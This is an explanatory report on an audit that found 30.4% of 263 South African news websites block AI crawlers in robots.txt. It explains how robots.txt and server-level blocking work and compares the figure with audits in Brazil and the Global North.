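# AI crawlers and South African news websites: who blocks them, who does not, and what blocking achieves

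## How a news website tells AI crawlers to stay away

"The Protocol Gap: South Africa", an audit of 263 South African news websites, found that 30.4% explicitly refuse at least one AI crawler, as Davis reported in *‘Extraction without compensation’* (2026) for the news site Daily Maverick. The International Fund for Public Interest Media, the Journalism Relay Project and the Gordon Institute of Business Science's Media Leadership Think Tank published the audit on 1 September 2026.

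An AI crawler is a program that collects web pages for an AI company, to train its models or to help them answer users' questions. The auditors counted refusals in robots.txt, a public text file that a website's owner places at the root of the site to ask automated visitors to stay out of all or part of it. Anyone can read a site's file by typing /robots.txt after its address, so an audit of this kind doesn't need the publishers' help.

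### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler requests a page, stores the response, and then requests the pages it links to. Search engines built their indexes this way long before AI companies began using crawlers. Every request includes a line of text, the user-agent header, that names the program sending it, as requests from ordinary browsers also do. According to OpenAI, GPTBot, which gathers its training text, currently sends a string containing "GPTBot/1.4" and a link to a page about the crawler's purpose. The crawler's operator chooses the name, and robots.txt cannot verify it.

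A crawler that follows the rules fetches robots.txt before anything else and searches it for its own name. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard for these files, define a simple format. A file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more User-agent lines and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, and each of those gives a path, meaning the part of a web address that follows the domain name. An imaginary newspaper might publish this:

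```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

Googlebot is the crawler that finds pages for Google Search. Every path on a site begins with a slash, so `Allow: /` opens the whole site to it. A crawler may already fetch anything that no rule disallows, but giving Googlebot its own group also exempts it from the wildcard group at the bottom, because a crawler ignores that group when it finds one under its own name. Googlebot may therefore fetch the archive, which is closed to most other crawlers.

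The next three lines put GPTBot and Google-Extended in one group, and `Disallow: /` refuses both of them the entire site.

The asterisk in the last group is a wildcard, so the group's rules apply to any crawler that no other group names. Those crawlers must keep out of /archive/, except for the free part, which the final line allows. The exception works because a crawler that finds two rules matching the same address must follow the one with the longer matching path, regardless of their order.

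ClaudeBot, the AI company Anthropic's crawler, is not listed in this file, so it falls under the wildcard group and may collect every article outside the archive. Disallowing GPTBot covers only that crawler, and a publisher has to add a line for each of the others, using the name its operator chose. A publisher can instead disallow everything under the wildcard and then allow selected crawlers by name. This covers crawlers the publisher has never heard of, but risks shutting out a useful one that the publisher forgot to list, such as a minor search engine's.

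If a site has no robots.txt file, the standard allows a crawler to fetch anything on the site, but if the server fails and returns an error, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. Crawlers may also use a stored copy of the file, normally for no more than 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to have any effect.

### Training, retrieval and users' questions

AI companies visit news sites for different purposes, and OpenAI runs a separately named program for each. GPTBot is a training crawler that gathers pages which may be used to train the models behind ChatGPT. OAI-SearchBot is a retrieval crawler that collects pages for ChatGPT's search answers. A site that disallows it drops out of those answers, although ChatGPT may still show a plain link to the site. ChatGPT-User is a fetcher. It visits a page when a user's question requires it and does not crawl the web automatically.

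OpenAI treats the settings for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot as independent, so a newspaper can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. If a site allows both, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the pages for both purposes. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to a third agent, ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the company used to list ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt governs, and dropped that wording on 9 December 2025. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since a browser does not consult robots.txt either when a person clicks on a link. But the distinction matters less to the publisher, because whether a crawler stored the article earlier or a fetcher retrieved it on request, its contents go into a chatbot's answer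 and the reader may never open the page.

Google makes a similar distinction. It says its common crawlers, including Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically, and it lists user-triggered fetchers as a separate class. One of these fetchers, Google-GeminiNotebook, requests individual pages that users of Google's Gemini Notebook tool have supplied as sources. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent, the name its AI agents use when they browse websites and carry out actions at a user's request, according to its *Changelog*.

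### Google-Extended is a setting

In the example file, the Disallow line for Google-Extended limits what Google may do with the imaginary newspaper's articles after collecting them. Googlebot still collects them as before. According to Google's documentation, the company's existing crawlers do the fetching, no request arrives under the name Google-Extended, and the robots.txt entry works "in a control capacity". Press reports, including Davis's, often wrongly describe Google-Extended as a crawler.

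Blocking Google-Extended limits the use of a site's content for training future versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It also limits grounding, which means giving the model material from Google's search index while it composes an answer, in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI, Google's service for business customers. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) points out that Google documents no way to refuse training while keeping grounding, so a newspaper that opts out of training also gives up its place in Gemini's sourced answers. The block does not change the newspaper's place in ordinary Google Search or its exposure to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. Google has begun to offer a separate opt-out for AI Overviews, described in its *Search generative AI control*.

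Google-Extended never makes requests, so it doesn't appear in a server's logs. A publisher can see in its logs whether GPTBot came back after a refusal, but has no comparable way to check whether Google kept an article out of Gemini's training data.

### One line for several companies

Refusing crawlers by name is tedious, and the list of names goes out of date. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to read a common instruction against training. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted the draft specification that same day to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. A site's owner refuses training at every participating company by writing `Disallow: /` in an ordinary robots.txt group named `__usage_ai-training`. The draft adds a name without changing the file's grammar, which matters because Google's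 software discards any line in robots.txt that it does not recognise.

A wildcard group never matches the new name, so, as Sasson explains, even a file that blocks all crawlers under the asterisk sets no preference in the new scheme. The instruction also covers only how a page is used. A training crawler that respects it will still fetch the article, so a publisher who wants to prevent that needs the older rules as well.

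None of the companies had started to honour the line when they announced it. Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, Google intends to follow in early 2027, and Anthropic has started building support but has not named a date, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives the timing as "the coming months" and adds that the company's existing controls will stay in force. Google will treat the line as a refusal of Google-Extended, which also covers grounding, unless the site has a separate rule for Google-Extended. A single line that needs no upkeep would save a small newsroom work, but it will affect only the companies that choose to take part.

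### Requests and barriers

Compliance with robots.txt has always been voluntary. Martijn Koster created the file in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for an IETF workshop. Search engines adopted the idea, and it was an unofficial standard for more than twenty years before the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. Koster and colleagues write in the standard that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise anyone who needs to control access to use a proper security measure such as a password. They also warn that listing a private path in robots.txt reveals its location, because the file is public.

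The rules have no binding legal force either, as the Protocol Gap report stresses. Only tests and server logs can show whether AI companies follow them anyway. A Disallow line does at least leave a dated public record that the publisher said no. At the report's launch, Sérgio Spagnuolo of the Journalism Relay Project put the message as "I didn't consent to that", according to Davis.

In server-level blocking, the publisher's server, or a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that filters its traffic, checks each request and returns an error instead of the article if the request comes from an unwanted crawler. This does not depend on whether the crawler follows the publisher's instructions. The usual clues to a crawler's identity are its user agent and IP address. OpenAI publishes the addresses its crawlers use, so a server can tell the real GPTBot from an impostor.

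A server can block only the crawlers it recognises, so one that presents itself as an ordinary browser from an unlisted address may get through. The server also cannot enforce a refusal of Google-Extended without blocking Googlebot, which would stop Google from crawling the site for Search.

The two methods work independently, so either can stop a crawler that the other lets through. In a guide for advertisers, OpenAI tells site owners whose pages its crawlers cannot reach to check robots.txt and, separately, any bot protection on the network. A researcher who reads only robots.txt files will miss sites that block crawlers at the server, so the share of South African news sites that refuse AI crawlers by either method could be higher than 30.4%.

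Server-level blocking takes more skill than editing a text file, or a contract with a firm that has that skill. Day and Woolbright announced in *Helping protect journalists and local news from AI crawlers with Project Galileo* that Cloudflare would provide its bot management and AI crawler controls free to the roughly 750 journalists, independent news organisations and non-profits around the world in its charitable programme. The announcement is Cloudflare's own description of its offer and does not include how many of them have switched the controls on.

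A paywall keeps out people as well as crawlers. It stops a crawler only if the server withholds the article until a subscriber logs in. Some paywalls send the full text to every visitor and only hide it on the screen, so a crawler can still read it. According to PPC Land, OpenAI said when it launched GPTBot that it would filter out sources behind paywalls, though this is another promise about the company's own conduct. A paywall is of little use to a publisher that depends on advertising and open traffic.

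### The South African news sector

The publishers facing these choices vary greatly in size. The Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2025) describes a sector of public and commercial broadcasters working in several languages, a small number of publishing groups with roots in print, and a few successful outlets that began online. News24 is the country's largest news site. It has a head of AI strategy, and its owner, Media24, also sells subscriptions to institutions, according to the Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026), a country page by Chris Roper of the civic technology network Code for Africa. The Mail & Guardian is well known but has a small staff, and said in the past year that it was cutting 12 of its 25 permanent newsroom employees. Community papers are smaller still. One of them, The Pondoland Times, uses AI to raise advertising revenue and produce copy. A fund run by the Association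 of Independent Publishers and Google has put R10.7 million (about $640,000) into 23 digital news projects, an average of about R465,000 each. Most of the 263 sites in the audit are small, community, vernacular (local-language) or independent outlets, according to Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate*.

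## What the audit of 263 South African sites measured and found

Three organisations that campaign for news publishers checked how the 263 sites treat AI crawlers. Anyone can repeat their count, so their interests are more likely to affect how they describe the result than the count itself. For example, they may affect whether the organisations see admitting AI crawlers as a problem. This report takes the audit's figures from Davis's article and a Daily Maverick chart of the same findings.

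### The organisations behind the audit

The International Fund for Public Interest Media describes itself as the first multilateral financing mechanism for independent media in low- and middle-income countries. Media executive Mark Thompson and Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa launched it in 2021, according to Axios' *International Fund for Public Interest Media looks to raise $150M* (2024). At the audit's launch, Irene Jay Liu, who directs the fund's work on AI and regulation, urged publishers to "decide collectively as an industry to advocate for specific remedies".

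The Media Leadership Think Tank belongs to the Gordon Institute of Business Science (GIBS), a business school in Johannesburg. Daily Maverick's *Inaugural launch of Executive Programme in Media Leadership* (2025) describes it as a research and advocacy body. In July 2023, a conference at the school adopted principles for policies that would require technology platforms and publishers to work out fair economic terms. Daily Maverick's *Big Tech and Journalism* (2023) reproduces the principles. The think tank later joined an alliance of civil society groups that took part in the Competition Commission's inquiry into digital platforms and the news media. Its priorities for 2026 include "defending publisher rights" in AI governance, according to *Collective resilience* (2026), the Global Forum for Media Development's interview with the think tank's director, Michael Markovitz.

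The fund and the think tank had already hosted a conference on technology and journalism together in Johannesburg in September 2025, and the fund was one of its two sponsors, according to GIBS's *Tech and Journalism in the Global South* (2025).

Sérgio Spagnuolo, a Brazilian journalist, spoke for the third organisation, the Journalism Relay Project. He founded the news outlet Núcleo and the data agency Volt Data Lab, and helped create Atlas da Notícia, which maps local news outlets in Brazil, according to JSK Fellowships' *Sérgio Spagnuolo*. In his essay *Finding a way to reclaim news distribution from Big Tech*, he writes that Núcleo's audience halved in 12 months, mostly because referrals from Google fell by 64%. He wants newsrooms to share audiences and expertise so that they depend less on technology companies. He acknowledges that Núcleo has accepted grants from some of those companies.

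Daily Maverick is also linked to the think tank. GFMD reports that Daily Maverick's chief executive, Styli Charalambous, created a training programme for media executives with Markovitz. As a South African news publisher, Daily Maverick also has a stake in how AI companies use journalism.

None of this is a reason to doubt the percentages, but it helps explain the wording. The audit's title treats the absence of a rule as a gap, and Daily Maverick's chart describes the smaller outlets as "almost entirely exposed". A publisher that wants chatbots to read and cite its articles would also count as exposed. Markovitz used the word more broadly at the launch, saying that every South African publisher is exposed because robots.txt only states a preference.

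The auditors recognise that some publishers deliberately leave their sites open to AI crawlers. According to Davis, they call this a "strategic trade-off" for publishers that need search traffic. An earlier edition, *The Protocol Gap: Brazil*, recommends that news organisations make their position public "whatever their stance". A newspaper could follow that advice by writing a rule that explicitly allows GPTBot, but it would still count in the headline figure as a site that does not block.

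### What the auditors counted

The auditors examined the sites in May 2026 and compared the results with a December 2025 baseline. They recorded whether each site had a robots.txt file and whether the file explicitly blocked at least one AI crawler. The Brazilian edition used the same definition in its November 2025 count.

Davis does not explain how the auditors chose the 263 sites. The choice matters because South Africa has no single agreed list of news websites. The Competition Commission's figures on visits from chatbots, for example, cover 222 sites. A list drawn from the members of publishers' associations would probably miss the smallest independent sites, whose staff may have no time to edit a robots.txt file. A list of the sites that appear most often in search results would favour big publishers.

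If the 263 sites were a random sample from a much larger number, the 95% margin of error would be about 5.6 percentage points, so the true blocking rate could be roughly 25% to 36%. If the audit was instead meant to cover every news site in the country, that margin would not apply, and the uncertainty would come from the sites it missed.

Davis names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as examples of companies that run AI crawlers, but does not list the user agents that the auditors looked for or say which ones South African publishers blocked most. Publishers in Brazil concentrated on blocking the best-known operators, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages AI companies have used for training. South African publishers may have copied similar lists into their files, but the Brazilian result does not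 prove that they did.

When a site counts as blocking if it blocks at least one crawler on the auditors' list, adding a name to the list can raise the blocking rate but never lower it. The effect could be large, because publishers can treat crawlers differently. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis by a consultancy, describes major publishers as weighing the protection of their content against the need to be found. Suppose that 50 of 100 publishers blocked GPTBot and 20 blocked OAI-SearchBot. An auditor would report a rate of 50% if they looked only for GPTBot, and 20% if they looked only for OAI-SearchBot.

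Google's settings make the list of AI crawlers harder to draw up. A newspaper that disallows only Google-Extended has refused some uses of its articles but has not blocked any crawler. Most people would call that a refusal of AI, and an auditor could reasonably include it. Googlebot is a harder case, because it collects pages for both search and Google's AI products. The introduction to the Brazilian edition includes it in a list of AI crawlers. Counting it would probably add few sites, because publishers that block it would lose visibility in Google Search.

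### From percentages to sites

The site counts and the last two percentages in this table are calculated from the figures Davis reports. Each site is 0.38% of the 263, so each reported percentage matches only one whole number of sites.

| What the site had in May 2026 | Share of sites | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| A robots.txt file that blocked at least one AI crawler | 30.4% | 80 |
| A robots.txt file without an AI block | 43.7% | 115 |
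| No robots.txt file | 25.9% | 68 |

The first two rows add up to the 195 sites (74.1%) that had a file. The last two add up to the 183 sites (69.6%) without an AI block. *Two-Thirds of South African News Sites Take No Action Against AI Scraping* (Whitehead, 2026) rounds this second figure down in its headline and reports it as "nearly seven in ten" in the text below.

Of the 183 sites that blocked no AI crawlers, 115 already had a robots.txt file. Their publishers, or the companies that maintain the sites, could disallow GPTBot by adding two lines to that file. Only 41% of the sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler.

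The existence of a file is weak evidence that a publisher has thought about AI at all, because the file may contain only instructions for search engines that a former employee wrote ten years ago. An auditor also cannot tell from a missing rule whether the editor decided to admit AI crawlers or has never heard of them. Both kinds of publisher could be among the 115 sites and among the 68 without a file.

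If the audit covered the same 263 sites both times, the December 2025 rate of 29.7% corresponds to 78 sites, and the rise to 30.4% amounts to two more. Because this is a net change, two publishers may have added a block while nobody else changed anything, or ten may have added one while eight removed theirs.

A steady rate could also hide large changes in how completely publishers block AI crawlers. If a newspaper had refused only GPTBot in December and then added ClaudeBot and a dozen others, its blocking would be more complete but the rate would stay the same. The rate would also stay the same if a publisher had written its list in 2023 and ignored every crawler that appeared afterwards, although its blocking would have become less complete.

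The count predates the common instruction against AI training that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised in October 2026 to read. That instruction tells AI companies not to train on a site's articles, but it does not tell crawlers to stay away, so anyone who repeats the audit will have to decide whether it counts as blocking.

### One blocked crawler or fifty

The blocking rate counts a site that refuses one AI crawler the same as a site that refuses fifty. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that, of 50 top news publishers, 34% blocked all 11 crawlers in the analysis and 14% blocked none. By the South African audit's definition, the blocking rate for that group would be 86%, even though more than half of the publishers blocked only some of the crawlers.

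Some of those publishers may have blocked GPTBot because they object to unpaid training, and allowed OAI-SearchBot because they hope ChatGPT will send them readers. Others may have blocked the only crawler they had read about. A single yes or no for each site doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Some evidence suggests that publishers that block one AI crawler usually block others. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, checked about 500 publishers. Of the 194 that blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, 86% also blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot, according to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. If South African publishers behave similarly, most of the 80 sites block crawlers from at least two companies. But about 27 of the 194 publishers did not block ClaudeBot, and small South African newsrooms may well have less complete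 blocklists than the publishers IPTC examined.

The difference could matter in a dispute. Davis reports that robots.txt rules have already appeared in legal complaints about unauthorised scraping in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. To show that it had refused Anthropic, a newspaper would need a rule that applied to ClaudeBot at the time of the visit. A rule that named only GPTBot would help little, although it would be enough to put the newspaper among the audit's 80.

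### Blocks that the count can miss or overstate

Rules for unnamed crawlers present another difficulty. Two imaginary newspapers might publish these files:

```
# Newspaper A
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /

# Newspaper B
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /archive/
```

Newspaper A's robots.txt file allows Googlebot and blocks every other crawler, including all AI crawlers, without naming them. Newspaper B's file names GPTBot but blocks it only from the archive, so OpenAI is still allowed to collect every new article. An auditor who searched for the names of AI crawlers next to a Disallow line would count B as blocking them and A as not blocking them, even though A's file is much stricter.

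Davis writes that the 30.4% "explicitly" block an AI crawler, and Whitehead writes that the rest take no "specific action". Both phrases suggest that the auditors looked for crawlers by name and did not count wildcard rules. Neither writer confirms this or explains how the auditors treated partial blocks. Files like A's also block Bing, so they are probably uncommon among publishers that need people to find them. Even so, ten such sites would add almost four percentage points to the rate, five times the rise between December and May.

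The audit also misses server-level blocks. As *The Protocol Gap: Brazil* notes, Cloudflare announced in July 2025 that its protections would block AI crawlers by default. A small publisher that uses Cloudflare could therefore be blocking crawlers without having written any rules, and the audit would list it as open. A count of robots.txt files is not enough to support Whitehead's headline that these sites are taking "no action".

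Researchers can look for some of these hidden blocks by requesting the same page twice, once with an ordinary browser's user agent and once with GPTBot's. If the server returns the article for the first request and an error for the second, the site is probably blocking GPTBot by its user agent. The test is unreliable for servers that also check IP addresses, since they may reject the researchers' request but admit the real GPTBot. Repeating the test for each crawler would take more work than reading 263 robots.txt files, but it would show whether the smaller sites are as open as those files suggest.

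If the auditors counted partial blocks as refusals, the audit would overstate how many sites refuse AI crawlers, because a site like Newspaper B still gives an AI company nearly everything it wants. Overlooked wildcards and server-level blocks would make the audit understate that number.

### Sites, owners and readers

The audit counts each site once, so News24, the country's biggest news site, has the same weight as a community paper with a few hundred readers would. This is a sensible way to learn how news organisations behave, and it makes small outlets more visible than they usually are in media research. But it provides only weak evidence of how much of the news South Africans read is open to AI crawlers. If the biggest publishers block more often than the rest, the 30.4% of sites that block at least one crawler must have more than 30.4% of the audience, and possibly most of it.

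Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* chose sites by audience instead, following the 15 most widely used online news sources in each country during 2023. It also used archived copies of robots.txt files from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Others could check the South African figures for December and May the same way, if the auditors published their list of sites and the archive had saved those files.

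Ownership also complicates the blocking rate, because one company can decide for dozens of sites. Caxton, a publisher of local newspapers, told the competition authority that it had more than 50. If 50 of those sites were among the 263 audited, a single decision at Caxton could move the national blocking rate by 19 percentage points. The rate would then reflect a few decisions by large groups as much as separate choices by editors.

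The small change since December suggests that no group of that size added or removed AI blocks across its sites between the two counts, unless another group did the opposite in the same period. A count by owner would show how many publishers refuse AI crawlers. The 80 blocking sites could belong to 80 different publishers, or to at most 31 if one publisher owned 50 of them.

### How far the blocking belongs to large publishers

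The audit's best-known finding is that large publishers do most of the blocking, but published accounts of it differ in strength. According to Davis, "mainly" big publishers with ample resources can block, and AI crawlers can "often" still collect what small, local-language and community newsrooms publish. According to the stronger version in Daily Maverick's chart, the ability to block belongs "overwhelmingly" to large publishers, and the smaller outlets, which are the majority of the 263, remain almost entirely exposed.

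GIBS summarised the result as "robots.txt use concentrated among the country's largest publishers" in a press release that the trade site Bizcommunity carried as *New report*. The summary makes more sense if GIBS meant the use of robots.txt against AI crawlers, because the literal reading is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If smaller outlets are the majority of the 263 sites, there are at most 131 larger ones, so at least 64 of the 195 sites with a robots.txt file must be smaller outlets.

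Neither Davis nor Daily Maverick's chart gives a blocking rate for each group or a size threshold for large publishers. The reported totals still allow a rough test of the claim that smaller outlets are "almost entirely exposed". If larger publishers ran 100 of the 263 sites, they could account for all 80 blocks, and every smaller outlet could be open. If they ran 60, at least 20 of the other 203 sites would have to block, or about one in ten, and the phrase would still be fair. If they ran 30, at least 50 of the other 233 would have to block, or more than one in five, and the phrase would be too strong.

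So the totals are compatible with Daily Maverick's description but do not prove it. They would also fit a much weaker pattern, such as 40% of 100 larger sites and about 25% of 163 smaller ones blocking at least one crawler. The audit's publishers presumably have the breakdown, since the finding depends on it, and a table of sites and blocks in each group would show whether the description is correct.

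Any such table would need a rule for local papers that belong to large companies. A Caxton title may have a tiny newsroom and serve one town while staff at the parent company look after its website, so it could be classed as a small community outlet or as part of a large publisher. The choice also affects how to interpret the lower rate among smaller outlets, which the auditors attribute partly to a lack of money and technical skill and partly to dependence on Google and other platforms. A small paper with a large owner might have the technical help and still depend heavily on Google, so checking its robots.txt file would be a useful first step in telling those explanations apart.

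## How South Africa compares with other audits

Daily Maverick wrote that South African news sites block AI crawlers at more than four times Brazil's rate, but at barely half the rate the Reuters Institute recorded among leading publishers in the Global North in 2023. The comparison with Brazil is much sounder. The comparison with the Global North sets a list of mostly small South African outlets against the biggest news sites in richer countries, so it mixes the effect of a publisher's size with the effect of its country.

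### Brazil

In November 2025, 7.2% of Brazilian news websites disallowed at least one AI crawler, according to *The Protocol Gap: Brazil*. South Africa's figure in May 2026 was 30.4%, which is 4.2 times as high. The difference in dates explains almost none of the gap, because South Africa's December 2025 baseline of 29.7% was already 4.1 times Brazil's figure. Both editions used the same definition, so that doesn't explain the gap either.

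About the same share of sites have a robots.txt file in South Africa (74.1%) and Brazil (75%). But among sites with the file, 41% block an AI crawler in South Africa, compared with just under 10% in Brazil.

The remaining possible explanation is the choice of sites. Suppose that in both countries 60% of large publishers and 5% of small ones block AI crawlers. The audits would then find the rates they did if large publishers ran 46% of the South African sites and 4% of the Brazilian ones. The choice of sites could therefore explain the whole gap, but the two lists would have to be very different. If large publishers ran 20% of the Brazilian sites, the same assumptions would give Brazil a rate of 16%, more than twice what the auditors found.

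An informal check from 2023 suggests that the biggest news sites in South Africa and Brazil differed little in whether they blocked OpenAI's crawlers. For the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change*, Marina Adami looked up the robots.txt files of the five online news brands with the highest weekly reach in each of five countries. Three of South Africa's five (News24, the Daily Sun and BBC News) blocked the crawlers. News24 began blocking GPTBot on 21 August 2023, two weeks after OpenAI published instructions for doing so. Two of Brazil's five, UOL and Record News, also blocked OpenAI's crawlers, as did three of the UK's, again including the BBC. Adami stresses that this was not academic research, and five sites are far too few to establish a national rate. If South Africa differs from Brazil as much as the audits suggest, most of the difference is probably among smaller sites.

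Brazilian publishers may have changed their robots.txt files since November 2025. In July 2026 Brazil's newspaper association, ANJ, issued the second edition of *Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Conteúdos Jornalísticos*, a guide to controlling AI companies' access. In it, ANJ urges members to publish machine-readable licensing terms and singles out the TDM Reservation Protocol, a way of reserving rights over automated text and data mining, as free and needing only a few hours of a developer's time. A newspaper that took only that step would still count as open in an audit of robots.txt rules.

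### Leading sites in the Global North

The Reuters Institute studied ten countries, including three in the Global South (Brazil, India and Mexico), but not South Africa. At the end of 2023, 48% of the leading news sites across the ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, and 24% blocked Google-Extended. South Africa's 30.4% is 63% of the OpenAI figure.

Leaving out the three southern countries, Brazil, India and Mexico, raises the benchmark. The share of sites blocking OpenAI ranged from 20% in Mexico and Poland to 79% in the United States. Since no country was below 20%, each of the three southern countries must have had at least three blocking sites out of 15, and the combined rate for the other seven cannot have exceeded about 61%. "Barely half" is therefore accurate only if Brazil and India were both at or very near 20%. If either was higher, the northern rate was lower and the gap with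 South Africa was smaller.

Blocking also varied widely by type of outlet. Among the leading sites, 57% of newspaper and magazine sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters' sites and 31% of those from outlets that began online. The last figure is almost the same as South Africa's overall rate in 2026.

### A more recent benchmark

The 2023 figures cover the first five months in which publishers could refuse GPTBot. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used archived robots.txt files to track later changes. They took 3,369 reputable news sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates the credibility of mainly English-language sources. The share that completely disallowed at least one of 63 AI user agents rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% in May 2025.

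Blocking was more common among the biggest sites. Press Gazette found in February 2024 that 61 of the 106 biggest news sites in the UK and US, or 58%, blocked at least one AI crawler. Nearly two years later, *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, an analysis by the digital PR platform BuzzStream, found that 79% of almost 100 such sites blocked at least one of six user agents associated with training. South Africa's rate is 38% of BuzzStream's figure, so the gap looks wider against this newer benchmark than it does in Daily Maverick's comparison.

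Much of the growth in blocking since early 2024 has come from publishers adding more crawlers to their lists. Among the reputable sites, the share disallowing GPTBot was 52.7% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later, while the share disallowing ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.0%. Most publishers that wanted to block OpenAI had apparently done so by May 2024, and many later added other companies. South Africa's rate barely changed between December and May, so it may also have levelled off, though at a lower level.

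Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' main result for reputable sites, 60.0%, is a share of the 3,179 sites with a valid robots.txt file, whereas the South African figure, 30.4%, is a share of all the sites in the audit. As a share of all 3,299 working sites, the 60.0% falls to about 58%. If South African publishers had the file as often as these sites do (96.4%), and those with a file blocked at the current rate, South Africa's figure would be about 40%. By this estimate, missing files account for roughly a third of the gap.

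Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also compared the reputable sites with misinformation sites. Of the 493 misinformation sites that had a robots.txt file, 9.1% blocked an AI crawler, about the same share as among Brazilian news sites with the file, so a low blocking rate is weak evidence of what kind of publisher runs a site. The researchers suggest that the misinformation sites may lack the awareness, technical capacity or desire to refuse crawlers. They also checked whether popularity explained the difference between reputable and misinformation sites. The two groups had similar blocking rates among roughly the 10,000 most popular websites but different rates below that, so popularity cannot be the whole explanation.

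### How much the definition matters

FT Strategies read the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026, and its results show how much the blocking rate depends on the definition of blocking. Fifty-seven publishers (81%) fully blocked at least one AI crawler. Sixty (86%) had a rule that named an AI crawler and restricted it at least partly. Including publishers whose general rules happened to restrict an AI crawler raises the total to 66 (94%).

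Counting a single crawler gives much lower figures. Of the 70 sites, 39 (56%) blocked GPTBot, 33 blocked Google-Extended and 16 (23%) blocked OAI-SearchBot. Twenty-three publishers blocked GPTBot but allowed OAI-SearchBot at least some access. All 70 sites allowed Googlebot at least some access.

The South African and Reuters Institute definitions of blocking differ less than these measures do. The Reuters Institute counted a site only if it blocked GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers. Including Google-Extended would add only about one site to its count, because 97% of the sites that blocked Google also blocked OpenAI. Including Common Crawl and other crawlers might add more. Partial blocks probably matter little too, since Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found them at only 0.7% of reputable sites with a robots.txt file.

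All of these audits miss server-level blocking, which could be a more serious omission. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested the homepages of 2,877 reputable sites while identifying themselves as ClaudeBot, and 24.8% appeared to refuse. They repeated the test as Anthropic-AI, another of Anthropic's crawler names. 486 sites refused both, but 250 of those, nearly 9% of the sites tested, had no robots.txt rule that fully blocked either name. Some of the 250 may have blocked other AI companies in robots.txt, but a reader of those files would not see that the sites were refusing Anthropic's crawlers.

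### How much the choice of sites matters

In 2026, IPTC's tracker covered about 500 publishers, of which 49.1% blocked at least one of 63 user agents. It includes publishers that a list of leading British and American sites would leave out. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a page on a newer way of stating preferences, lists outlets in Bolivia, Cambodia, Suriname and Norway. The tracker also counts publishers that refuse IPTC's own crawler, because dropping them would remove some of those most likely to refuse AI companies.

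IPTC's method could produce a higher rate than the method used for the South African count, for two reasons. Its list of 63 names includes a few that are not specifically AI crawlers, such as Bing's and the Internet Archive's. It also tests whether each crawler may visit the site, so a wildcard rule counts as a block. But a site that blocks all crawlers except a chosen few would almost certainly block an obscure one such as Jetslide, and only 4.7% of the sites do, so wildcard rules can't add much to the rate.

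| Audit | Sites | Date | What counts as blocking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African audit, as reported by Davis | 263 news sites | May 2026 | Explicitly blocks at least one AI crawler | 30.4% |
| *The Protocol Gap: Brazil* | Brazilian news sites | November 2025 | Disallows at least one AI crawler | 7.2% |
| Reuters Institute | 15 leading news sites in each of ten countries | End of 2023 | Blocks GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers | 48% |
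| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,179 reputable and 493 misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | 2025 | Fully disallows at least one of 63 AI user agents | 60.0% of reputable sites, 9.1% of misinformation sites |
| BuzzStream | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | Published January 2026 | Disallows at least one of six training user agents | 79% |
| IPTC | About 500 publishers in many countries | 2026 | Closes the site to at least one of 63 user agents | 49.1% |
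| FT Strategies | 70 large publishers | July 2026 | Fully blocks at least one AI crawler | 81% |

The rates for GPTBot alone show the effect of the sample most clearly, because the definition hardly varies between audits. Among BuzzStream's top sites, 62% blocked GPTBot, compared with 56% of FT Strategies' large publishers, about 52% of the reputable sites and 38.1% of IPTC's publishers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined a much broader range of websites and found a rate of a little over 14% in the category "News & Politics", which includes more than news publishers.

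GPTBot blocking rates differ by almost 48 percentage points across the samples, and South Africa's rate is about 18 points below the Reuters Institute's ten-country figure. The samples also differ in language, country and date, so size alone doesn't explain the whole range. Date probably explains little of it, because the GPTBot rate among reputable sites changed little after May 2024.

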